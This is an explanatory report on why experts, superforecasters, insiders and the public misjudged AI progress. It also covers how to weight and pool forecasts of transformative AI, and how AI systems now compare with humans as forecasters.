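An exponential and an S-curve are almost identical at first, so forecasters can't tell from early scores how soon progress will slow. Even those who agree that progress follows an S-curve can disagree about where on the curve AI is now.

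In the rationales quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, one optimist expected gains on FrontierMath to speed up as scores approached 50%, while a common view among pessimists was that the fastest progress was over. The best score the forecasters had been given was 19%. Growth on a symmetrical S-curve is fastest halfway up, so the pessimists' view implied that scores would level off below 38%. Scores passed 40% by the end of 2025.

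The same reasoning can also make forecasts too high. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and that some of them had argued that scores were on the steep part of the curve.

A straight-line forecast of FrontierMath scores would have been more accurate than the forecasts of LEAP's experts, who underestimated progress. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 34% by the end of 2025 and 78% by the end of 2027, while the experts' median forecasts were 31% and 55%. Linear thinking therefore can't be the main reason for their underestimate, and they must have expected progress to slow down. Some thought companies would lose interest in the benchmark, and others doubted that language models could do advanced mathematics at all.

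### When progress comes from another subfield

An expert may know one approach to a problem very well and miss a better one developed elsewhere. Rémi Coulom, whose predicted date for Go was eight years too late, had pioneered the search method that the strongest Go programs used. AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining this kind of search with deep neural networks, which had recently transformed image recognition.

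If this were a common cause of error, people from different fields should make different forecasts. LEAP compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the same people answered many related questions.

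This is one of the few direct tests of any explanation, and it counts against large differences between broad professions. But it compared what people forecast, not how accurate they were. It also grouped all computer scientists together, so it couldn't distinguish specialists in language models from those in robotics.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts may also hold on to a theory after the evidence has turned against it. The best-known study of this problem is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" meant if they could differ so much (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

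In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 probability estimates he had collected over almost two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions asked whether something, such as economic growth, would increase, decrease or stay the same. As a group, the experts did little better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance.

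Tetlock also gave them a questionnaire about how they thought. He called people who explained events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and doubted each "foxes", borrowing the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Being left-wing or right-wing made much less difference. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they presumably knew enough to find an argument for almost anything. Even the foxes lost to simple rules that extended recent trends.

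After a failed forecast, hedgehogs were more likely to say that they had almost been right, or that the event would still happen later. Excuses like these let forecasters keep their theories, so they learn little from the mistake.

Armstrong describes experiments that suggest how this happens. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increased. Most people guessed something narrower, such as adding two each time, and tested only sequences that fitted their guess. Only about a quarter found the rule. In another experiment, by George Strickler, people with high expertise rejected valid evidence against their views, while people with much less expertise used it to improve their accuracy.

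Strickler's result supports the downward bend in Armstrong's curve of accuracy against expertise, but non-experts share this weakness. In a third experiment, clinicians saw nonexistent connections in invented patient data, and non-experts expected the same connections.

Some of LEAP's rationales sound like they were written by hedgehogs. One mathematician called language models "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and doubted they would ever excel at complex mathematics. But a hedgehog's big idea could just as easily be that superintelligence is imminent, so Tetlock's results give a reason to expect overconfidence in both directions rather than a consistent lag. Those results also come from political forecasts, and nobody appears to have given AI forecasters his questionnaire and then checked whether the foxes were more accurate.

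### The cost of a bold claim

A researcher may look more foolish for predicting a breakthrough that doesn't happen than for being too cautious, because many colleagues have usually been too cautious as well. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt correctly predicted AI's advances in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

If fear of ridicule makes experts cautious, their anonymous forecasts should be bolder than their public ones. The surveys of AI researchers don't publish names beside answers, and LEAP quotes its panelists anonymously, yet both groups predicted much slower AI progress in mathematics than occurred. Fear of ridicule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those errors, although people may repeat in private the answers they are used to defending in public. Researchers could measure the effect by asking experts the same question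 with and without publishing their names.

Bold claims can also help a reputation. A company leader or media commentator gets more attention for an exciting forecast than for a dull one, and few people later check whether the forecast came true.

### What insiders know and control

Lab insiders have three advantages over other experts. They see results before release, like the participant who knew GPT-4's score months early. They know how much their company plans to spend, and so roughly how large its next model will be. They can also make some forecasts come true, because a company can decide to train its models for a particular benchmark.

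In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI was the first to solve the problem with AI, 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His statement was therefore a good guide to how close AI was, though not to which company would succeed.

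Mayland said Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his own forecast. Because he couldn't judge the mathematical question, he judged how seriously to take the head of a leading laboratory instead. Panelists who hadn't seen the statement couldn't do the same.

LEAP can't measure the value of inside knowledge well. Few of its panelists work at leading AI companies, and several skip questions on which they have inside information, so LEAP lacks the forecasts that would show how much insiders know.

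### Optimism from money and self-selection

Insiders may also expect rapid progress for reasons unrelated to evidence. A company can attract investors and staff more easily when people believe its technology will soon be important. People who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to choose a career in it, and to stay if their colleagues agree. These pressures should lead insiders to predict advances too early, even when a technology is progressing slowly.

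The promises of driverless taxis fit this pattern, as does Tichy's finding that top specialists in business were more optimistic than those in universities. But LEAP's industry staff did not consistently forecast faster progress than its economists or policy researchers, so working in the industry seems to have had little effect on that panel's forecasts. Self-selection could still affect all the groups, since economists who study AI also chose the subject.

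Inside information and optimism both lead insiders to expect faster progress than outsiders, so a single survey can't show which one explains the difference. It would be more informative to ask both groups the same question before and after a model's release. Suppose insiders forecast a benchmark score of 70% for the end of the year, outsiders forecast 50%, and the company then releases a model that scores 68%. If the insiders had already seen that result when they made their forecast, the outsiders should move to about 70% and the insiders should barely change. If the insiders were simply more optimistic, they should raise their forecast too, perhaps to 85%, and the gap should remain.

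Researchers could also ask insiders about technologies they have no private information about, such as fusion power. Unusually high forecasts for those technologies would suggest that the insiders are optimistic in general. Companies may forbid staff to reveal what they know, but researchers could keep the forecasts sealed until after the product's release.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar test that used hypothetical results. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of much faster AI progress once they assumed that AI could succeed at month-long research projects, so much of their disagreement was about what AI would be able to do. Assuming success on day-long tasks revealed little, because many of them already expected it by 2027. This kind of test needs a result that would surprise at least one of the groups.

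### Base rates and the superforecasters

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for the details of the case. If one in twenty governments of a certain kind falls each year, they start near 5%, even when the news is dramatic. This works well in geopolitics because most crises pass without a coup or a war, and people who follow the news closely tend to overreact.

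Relying on base rates fails when forecasters choose the wrong one. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize problem in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any five years is about 18%. But Mayland noted that the problems had existed for about 100 years on average, and one solution in a century gives only about 5%. Both figures come from people working without AI, so neither was much use once AI became good at mathematics.

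A benchmark score can rise quickly at a steady rate, so a forecaster who expects the rate to change little will predict larger gains than one who expects the score to change little. In 2022 the MATH benchmark was only a year old, which gave superforecasters a short record of scores to work from. Many relied instead on the much longer record of AI researchers promising too much.

Forecasters who trust trends have the opposite problem, doing better on technology than on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he was wrong about politics, which has few steady trends to extrapolate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into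 ideological camps. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that the method that worked badly for superforecasters on benchmarks may work better on political questions.

Cautious forecasts still seem to do well on the spread of AI products. The median superforecaster's forecast for driverless taxis in 2027 was close to Mayland's and far below the experts', and it looks more accurate than theirs so far. However, superforecasters sometimes expect more change than experts. They predicted that AI-discovered drugs would bring in 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts predicted 25%.

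#### Why they had moved by 2026

By spring 2026 superforecasters expected some AI milestones sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both the first survey and the one nine months later, so new panelists don't explain the change in superforecasters' views. In the first survey, superforecasters most often thought AI would be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, like credit cards, but in the later one they most often chose "technology of the century", like electricity.

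One possible reason is that the base rate had changed. METR had published time horizons going back several years, so a forecaster who distrusted bold stories could extend the trend. The habit of relying on base rates, which had led superforecasters to underestimate progress in 2022, would then have led them to predict faster progress than experts who expected a slowdown.

Superforecasters may also be quicker to admit mistakes, since they built their reputations on scored forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind after AI began to solve important open problems in mathematics and to place highly in forecasting contests. He also works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a reason to view AI forecasting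 favorably.

Both explanations fit the data, but superforecasters may also have raised their expectations more because they started lower and had more room to move. Asking forecasters about technologies with and without a clear trend line could help separate these explanations. Forecasters who follow new base rates should change their minds mainly where such a line exists.

### The public

Most people learn about AI from the news and from products they use, so they may know that it is improving without knowing how fast. LEAP's question about drugs shows how this can affect a forecast. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 2.5% of new-drug sales in 2027 and 15% in 2040, while experts expected 1.6% and 25%. Several panelists pointed out that a new drug usually takes more than ten years to reach the market, so someone who knows this will expect little by 2027 but may still expect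 a great deal by 2040.

The public may give early dates for human-level AI because they read the questions loosely, and this could also have affected LEAP's results. Its public respondents expected lower FrontierMath scores than the experts did, but their average forecast for the vaguer "rapid progress" scenario was higher, at 26% against the experts' 23%.

That scenario question is poor evidence, though. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misunderstood it, partly because it was long and complicated. Experts can misread questions too. The institute had to drop another question, about AI in classrooms, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

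LEAP's researchers examined low effort more directly than any other explanation. They removed 35 members of the public and two experts who had rushed through the surveys and written almost nothing. They then compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected faster progress. On drug discovery, electricity use, driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize problems, the less accurate people tended to expect more progress, though the relationship was weak.

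The less accurate members of the public expected more progress on those questions, which suggests that careless answers did not lower the public's forecasts. But past accuracy is only a rough measure of effort, and the researchers compared members of the public only with each other. To learn how much effort matters, they could pay a random half of the public participants to spend as long on each survey as superforecasters do.

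## How to weight sources on transformative AI

Forecasts of when AI will match or outdo people range from "already" to the middle of the century and beyond. Anyone who wants a single probability has to check whether the forecasters were answering the same question, then decide how much each forecast should count.

The later dates mostly come from surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

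The earliest dates come from AI companies and from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that "AGI has arrived."

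| Forecaster | Sample | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Panel of 339 | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Panel of 60 | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| ESPAI, tasks | 1,714 researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
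| ESPAI, occupations | 774 researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus | Anyone who joins | By early 2026 | AI passes a fixed set of tests, including robotics | About 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Six authors | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | One person | November 2026 | AI can do the thinking that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
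| Demis Hassabis | One person | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Jensen Huang | One person | September 2026 | No definition given | Already here |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecast date is the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. LEAP's date should be later than the date someone first builds such a system, because a model that a company kept for its own use would not count and the panel may take time to agree.

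The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Both estimates are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

These details can't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are so much earlier. Its milestone is harder in most respects, since the AI must beat top experts at virtually everything. If the two groups agreed about how fast AI was improving, the project's date should be later. The other group's milestone also requires a commercial release and the panel's agreement, but waiting for those is unlikely to add twenty years.

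Some of the gap comes from timing. LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If its milestone has a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, a 30% chance of a slowdown lowers the overall chance to 38% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%).

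The rest is probably real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

Definitions matter more for claims that AGI is already here. Huang made such a claim, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the GPT-6 Astra model, but neither defined AGI. People can disagree even about results on a fixed test. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next.

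None of these milestones is transformative AI, which has to actually change society, not just be capable of changing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes between the time until a system exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the course of events.

In its closest question to transformative AI, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact at least as great as agriculture's, made up of 24% for one comparable to agriculture's and 11% for one comparable to the rise of humans. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

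Yet the experts' AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Some panelists may think AI can transform society without meeting the AGI definition, or may not have compared their two answers. The gap may also be partly statistical, because the impact figures are means and the AGI figures are medians. A few very high answers raise a mean but barely affect a median.

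### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose three sources, using the same definition, put the chance of transformative AI by a certain year at 9%, 25% and 60%. The simplest way to combine them is an ordinary average with equal weights, which gives 31.3%.

Another method averages the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converts the result back to a probability. The combined probability *P* satisfies

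ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + *w*₂ ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) + *w*₃ ln(*p*₃/(1 − *p*₃))

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The three log-odds are −2.31, −1.10 and 0.41. Their average is −1.00, which corresponds to 26.8%. Someone who trusted the middle source most might choose weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead.

| Method | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 31.3% | 32.3% |
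| Average of log-odds | 26.8% | 29.1% |

The right way to combine the three sources depends on why they disagree. If they represent three equally likely theories, exactly one of which is right, the ordinary average is the correct probability. If they are three imperfect readings of the same evidence, averaging log-odds makes more sense.

Averaging log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently. If a new result doubles the odds in all three forecasts, they rise to 16.5%, 40% and 75%. Their log-odds average is then 42.3%, the same as doubling the odds of the earlier combined forecast. With ordinary averaging, the result depends on whether the update comes before or after the averaging. Averaging the new forecasts gives 43.8%, while doubling the odds of the old average gives 47.7%.

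The drawback of averaging log-odds is that a single extreme forecast can dominate. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 9%, the ordinary average would fall only to 28.4%, but the log-odds average would fall to 7.4%. A forecaster who entered a very small number without much thought would largely determine the result.

In the main example, all four combinations lie between 26.8% and 32.3%, while the sources range from 9% to 60%. The choice of sources therefore matters much more than the formula. Forecast dates are also best combined by pooling each source's probability for a given year, because averaging 2027 and 2050 gives a year around 2038, which may be a poor summary of both views.

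### Weights from past accuracy

The best-known method for basing weights on accuracy is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the Netherlands. Experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each one, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*:

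*I* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

If the record is perfect, *I* is zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst looks up 2*NI* in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of seed questions.

With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. An expert with 1, 8, 9 and 2 gets a calibration score of 0.83. An overconfident expert with 5 in each interval gets about 0.00014, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only 10%.

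The model also scores information, which measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a broad background distribution. Experts who stay calibrated by giving enormous ranges therefore score lower. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration usually has the larger effect on the weights, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a few times.

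The method suits questions such as how quickly a volcano may erupt, because analysts can find many similar questions with known answers. Nobody has 20 resolved questions about AI with a twenty-year horizon, so an analyst would have to use benchmark scores from the past few years. The chi-squared calculation also assumes that the seed questions are independent. An expert who misjudged how fast language models would improve could miss ten benchmarks and lose almost all their weight because of that one mistake.

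Weighting sources by past accuracy may not be worth the effort if their records are similar. In the XPT, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Weighting sources equally captures most of this benefit without anyone having to estimate which are more accurate.

### Correcting a known bias

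If a source has consistently been too cautious or too bold, one can adjust its forecasts before pooling them. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that the wait may be up to three times as long as they promise, which would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine. AGI would then arrive between late 2028 and 2035, a range that includes the Metaculus date but ends well before LEAP's.

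Probabilities are easier to adjust as odds. Suppose events that a source gave a 20% chance have happened 40% of the time. The true odds were then 2.67 times the stated odds, and the same adjustment turns a 9% forecast into 21%. If the record is short, a smaller adjustment is safer. Halving it on the log-odds scale gives 14%.

Forecasters' past errors should be used cautiously to correct their new forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to four AI outcomes, all of which happened. Correcting their forecasts to match that record would mean treating anything they consider unlikely as certain, even though the four outcomes largely reflect one surprise. Superforecasters have since moved their forecast dates much earlier, so applying a correction from 2022 to their 2026 forecasts would adjust for an error they may already have fixed.

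Different track records can also suggest correcting forecasts in opposite directions. In the Tel Aviv study of a million questions, forecasting platforms' probabilities on technology questions were too high. But most forecasts of AI benchmarks since late 2024 were too low. The benchmark record is a better guide to what AI will be able to do, while the general technology record may be a better guide to when companies will launch products.

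The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Progress ran at about three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. But in August 2026, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues now estimate from METR's report that AI has produced a speedup of that size at Anthropic. Correcting their latest forecast for the overestimate in *AI 2027* would ignore this more recent underestimate.

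### Sources that share evidence

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier, but they were mostly reacting to the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues say it was the biggest single influence on their new forecast. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, saw a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2028. The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. All six now think this will probably happen in 2027.

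Their methods broadly agree, but they also share much of their evidence:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
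| Use the team's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

If METR overestimated the acceleration, the full model's date would be too early, and errors in Anthropic's figures could skew the results of several methods at once. The full model is also sensitive to small additions. When the team added a requirement that its runs match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later because the growth since May looked less steep.

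Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings on how far AI speeds up AI research, but now says in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are reacting too strongly to them. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from outside it. METR's report does not cover progress in those fields. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration.

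Mowshowitz complains instead that many people should have moved their dates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid internal progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

A simple formula shows how much shared evidence matters. If *n* equally good sources have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, together they are worth about

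*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only 1.2.

Suppose two more forecasters in the earlier example read the same report as the 60% source and also say 60%. The equally weighted average of all five forecasts rises to 42.8%, although the two new ones add no information. Treating the three 60% forecasts as one source brings the average back to 31.3%. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift to earlier dates across surveys, markets and models of computing power as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. But the methods are less independent than they appear, because forecasters using each method watched the same AI models improve, and survey respondents can read the other forecasts.

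### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

Weighting forecasts of transformative AI by the forecasters' past accuracy assumes that people who forecast the next two years well will also forecast the next twenty well. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then compared their estimates of long-run risks to humanity. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

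Forecasters who were accurate in the short run didn't lean clearly towards either high or low risk, so giving them more weight would hardly change the pooled estimate. A real link between short-run accuracy and risk estimates could have gone unnoticed, since participants differed little in accuracy and only 38 questions had resolved. Nobody can yet tell whether these forecasters are also more accurate at long range, because the long-range answers aren't known.

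Forecasts of AI itself have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people's dates for transformative AI also depend on how well they think benchmarks measure progress. Grading their benchmark forecasts doesn't test that belief.

The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will help because they cover eight years instead of two or three. They include questions about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI and the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work.

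### Recent AI records, general skill or neither

People who forecast AI progress by extending past trends have done well since late 2024. Todd had expected four sources of progress to continue through 2028, including larger training runs and more computing time for each answer, and so far they have. How much this record should count depends partly on whether these forecasters are right that AGI will arrive soon. If AGI is only two or three years away, forecasting it is not much harder than forecasting the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so a good recent record should count for a lot. It is much less relevant if AGI is twenty years away.

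Nardo argues that their methods will also become less useful, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Nobody can predict from a trend line whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a political backlash. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. This seriously limits forecasts of transformative AI, which depend on how society responds as well as on what AI can do.

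Superforecasters have shown skill on a wider range of subjects, and most have no career in AI to protect. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 contests on the day before the election. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, better than Polymarket's 0.101. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters stayed ahead whoever won there. The sample is small, and many of the races probably depended on the same national mood.

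Accuracy one day before an election is also weak evidence of accuracy about AI in 2045. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Choosing between superforecasters and experts now makes little difference, because LEAP's median dates for the two groups are only three years apart. Whether to trust either group over the company leaders and the AI Futures Project matters much more.

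Sarma and colleagues suggest not relying on any of these sources for a precise date. They point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and they recommend using forecasts to describe situations worth preparing for. Governments could also decide beforehand what evidence would make them reconsider. For example, they should drop the assumptions behind later dates if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or carries out more than half of AI research.

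Planners still need a probability to decide how much to spend, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose preparing for transformative AI by 2030 costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if it arrived. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, whether it is 9% or 60%. The weights matter when some sources' estimates are below 5% and others' are above it.

The evidence favours weighting sources differently for different questions. A source's recent record of forecasting AI deserves extra weight on what AI will be able to do within two or three years. That record deserves less weight on how quickly people will use AI, and people who know the industries involved deserve more. For forecasts more than about ten years out, no group has a record that justifies moving far from equal weights, with sources that share evidence counted as one.

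### AI systems as forecasters

On ordinary questions, AI systems now forecast about as accurately as skilled people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. For the first time, an AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Earlier successes had been on questions about regular data series, such as share prices.

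The comparison is not entirely fair to the humans. Good Judgment points out that the superforecasters' results come from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time.

Live contests avoid this weakness. According to de Neufville, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in August. They held the top two places when the contest ended in September, which was the first time an AI had won it.

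Metaculus also runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and teams of AI programs. The table shows the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Negative numbers mean the professionals were ahead.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
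| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Wilson calculates that if the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they were equal. For spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% range from a professional lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. Four professionals finished above every program in the summer, so the best individual people remain ahead.

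AI forecasts may add little to a pool that already includes market prices. Good Judgment notes that when researchers showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an older model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market, but according to its explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Counting both the market and an AI that follows it gives the market nearly double weight.

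Nobody knows whether AI systems can forecast transformative AI, because their good results come from questions that resolved within weeks or months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test about a year earlier in which AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would affect the chance of another. These questions matter because the date of transformative AI may depend on whether governments or companies slow its development. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing AI on a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs.

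AI forecasters seem to have the same trouble predicting AI as people do. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI solved one in September. AI systems learn from human writing and often read the same forecasts as people, so they may have made the same mistake for the same reasons. However, an event with a 5% chance will sometimes happen, and some experts doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast.
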